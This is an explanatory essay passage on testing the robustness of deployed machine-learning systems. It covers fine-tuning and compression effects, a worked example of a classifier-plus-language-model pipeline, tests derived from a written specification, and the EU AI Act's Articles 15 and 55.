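Many deployed models are not clearly general-purpose or task-specific. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, classify content according to a policy that the user supplies. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes them as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose open models. Like a BERT classifier, they perform one task, but the user can change the policy without retraining them.

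The report also includes results for chat, which the models aren't meant for. OpenAI tested how safely they behave in chat and how well they handle several languages there, because people can still use open models that way. OpenAI points out that the language results don't directly measure how well the models classify content. A platform that wants to know whether the models can apply its policy to posts in Turkish would have to test that itself.

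A general-purpose model's robustness score may not hold after fine-tuning. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* tests this by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on one task from a set of related image tasks, measuring its performance on all the others, and repeating this for each task. Fine-tuning generally made the models worse on the other tasks. Models pre-trained on large, varied datasets started out the most robust but lost the most robustness, and those with the richest pre-training ended up the least robust.

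A firm that picks the most robust general-purpose model from a ranking and then fine-tunes it could therefore be relying on the reverse of the ranking it needs. Shi and colleagues found that CLIP's apparent loss of effective robustness in fine-tuning came largely from the choice of reference test, but that explains less here, because these models' performance on the other tasks actually fell.

The loss also depends on how the firm fine-tunes. Two methods designed to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks kept the models robust. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

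$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ before fine-tuning, $F_i$ estimates how important that parameter was to the earlier training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can still change, but the penalty is larger for changes to the parameters that mattered most. The other method, learning without forgetting, penalises the network when its outputs on the new training images differ from the original model's. So a benchmark for fine-tuned models has to report the fine-tuning method as well as the starting model.

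Compression raises a similar problem. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory the parameters need to about a quarter, but it also shifts their values slightly. On clean inputs, the right answer often scores far above the others, so a small shift doesn't matter. Altered inputs tend to bring the top scores closer together, so compression could change more answers there. Accuracy on clean inputs wouldn't show this. A firm that runs a 4-bit model should test that version and compare it with the original on the same altered inputs to see how many answers differ.

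### Why a pipeline needs its own test

Firms also combine small and large models. Suppose a parcel firm sends every customer message to a small classifier. The firm uses the classifier's answer if the classifier is confident, and otherwise sends the message to a language model, which costs more. The firm tests the classifier, the language model and the whole pipeline on 1,000 messages, first in the customers' own words and then reworded.

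| Messages sorted correctly | Own words | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 90.0% | 78.5% |
| Language model alone | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Pipeline | 93.8% | 85.5% |

On the original messages, the pipeline is better than either model alone. The classifier labels 800 messages with high confidence and gets 768 right. The other 200 go to the language model, which gets 170 right, for a total of 938 out of 1,000.

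After the rewording, the classifier is still confident about 750 messages, but it sorts only 645 of them correctly. The language model sorts 210 of the remaining 250 correctly. The pipeline therefore gets 855 messages right, and its accuracy falls by 8.3 points, although the language model's accuracy alone would have fallen by only 1.5. Of the 145 errors, 105 are messages that the classifier got wrong with confidence, so the pipeline never passed them to the language model. Even a perfect language model would raise the pipeline's accuracy only to 89.5%.

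The pipeline's accuracy depends on which messages the classifier passes on, as well as on the two models' scores. Suppose instead that the classifier makes the same 215 errors on the reworded messages but is unsure about all of them, so they are all among the 250 messages it passes on. It correctly classifies all 750 messages it keeps, the language model still gets 210 of its 250 right, and the pipeline reaches 96%. The two models still score 78.5% and 91.5%, but the pipeline's failure rate falls from 14.5% to 4%.

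It is important that the classifier's confidence falls when it starts making mistakes, and a benchmark that records only right and wrong answers can't show whether it does. An attacker would also have an easier job than the language model's score suggests, because they only need to find wording that makes the small classifier confidently wrong.

Some pipelines run several models on every message and combine their votes. Salman and colleagues tried this with spam detectors and found that it worked best against altered messages when a single vote was enough to mark a message as spam. An altered message then has to fool every detector, which is harder if the detectors split text into tokens in different ways. But a mistake by any one detector is then enough to flag a legitimate message. If three detectors each independently flag 2% of legitimate messages, the combination flags 5.9%. Salman and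 colleagues therefore suggest different settings for different traffic, since losing a bank's security code is worse than receiving another advertisement.

### Deriving the tests from a written specification

If the system could be a small classifier, a language model or both, the designer can start from what the system has to do instead of from a kind of model. The firm writes down the intended use, the changes it expects in the inputs and the losses it can accept, and then turns each statement into a test. These are the parts that Freiesleben and Grote say a claim about robustness needs, filled in for one system. The parcel firm might write:

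| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Customers type on phones, and one message in five has a typing error | Add typical errors to a fifth of a sample of real messages. Accuracy may fall by at most 2 points. |
| One customer in ten writes in a second language | Score these customers' messages separately. Accuracy must be at least 90%. |
| Reports of leaking parcels must reach a person | Reword 500 such reports in five ways each. A report fails if any version goes to the wrong place, and at most 1% may fail. |
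| The sorter must answer within half a second | Apply this limit in every test and count late answers as wrong. |

These requirements don't specify a kind of model, but they may rule some out. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took more than a second on at least half of the requests in every task. At that speed, it would fail the last requirement regardless of its accuracy.

The firm can also use the specification to decide how many items to test. If a system passes all of $n$ independent tests, the firm can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 500 reports and no failures, this bound is 0.6%, which is low enough for a limit of 1%. With 100 reports it would be 3%, so even a perfect score would not show that the system meets the requirement.

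A specification covers only what its writers thought of. If it doesn't mention that clinics can be dimly lit, nobody tests the eye-scan model on dark images. A firm can reduce this risk by running the system on a small share of real inputs before launch and adding a requirement for each new kind of failure. It could also include a few deliberately strange inputs, as LAION-C does, although passing those is weak evidence about ordinary use. The results are also hard to compare across firms, since each has written its own test. That is a serious drawback for a public ranking of models, but acceptable for a firm deciding whether to launch its own sorter.

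### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates the system in use from the general-purpose model behind it. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and providers must take measures against attacks such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. The same requirements apply whether the system runs a small network or a large language model.

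Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could harm the public on a large scale. These providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce those risks. The article doesn't require the model to be accurate at any particular task.

| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
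|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A high-risk system with an intended purpose | A general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| What the provider must do | Make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks |
| When it applies | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover | Since 2 August 2025 |

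An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the original Act's dates for high-risk systems.

Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool for reading chest X-rays. The model's provider may have tested thoroughly whether people can get the model to help with weapons, which would count towards Article 55. A hospital would learn almost nothing from those tests about whether the tool still finds a collapsed lung when the scanner changes. Article 15 requires the company to show that it does, so the company needs to test the finished tool, including any fine-tuning, compression and filters, on the kinds of scans that hospitals will give it.
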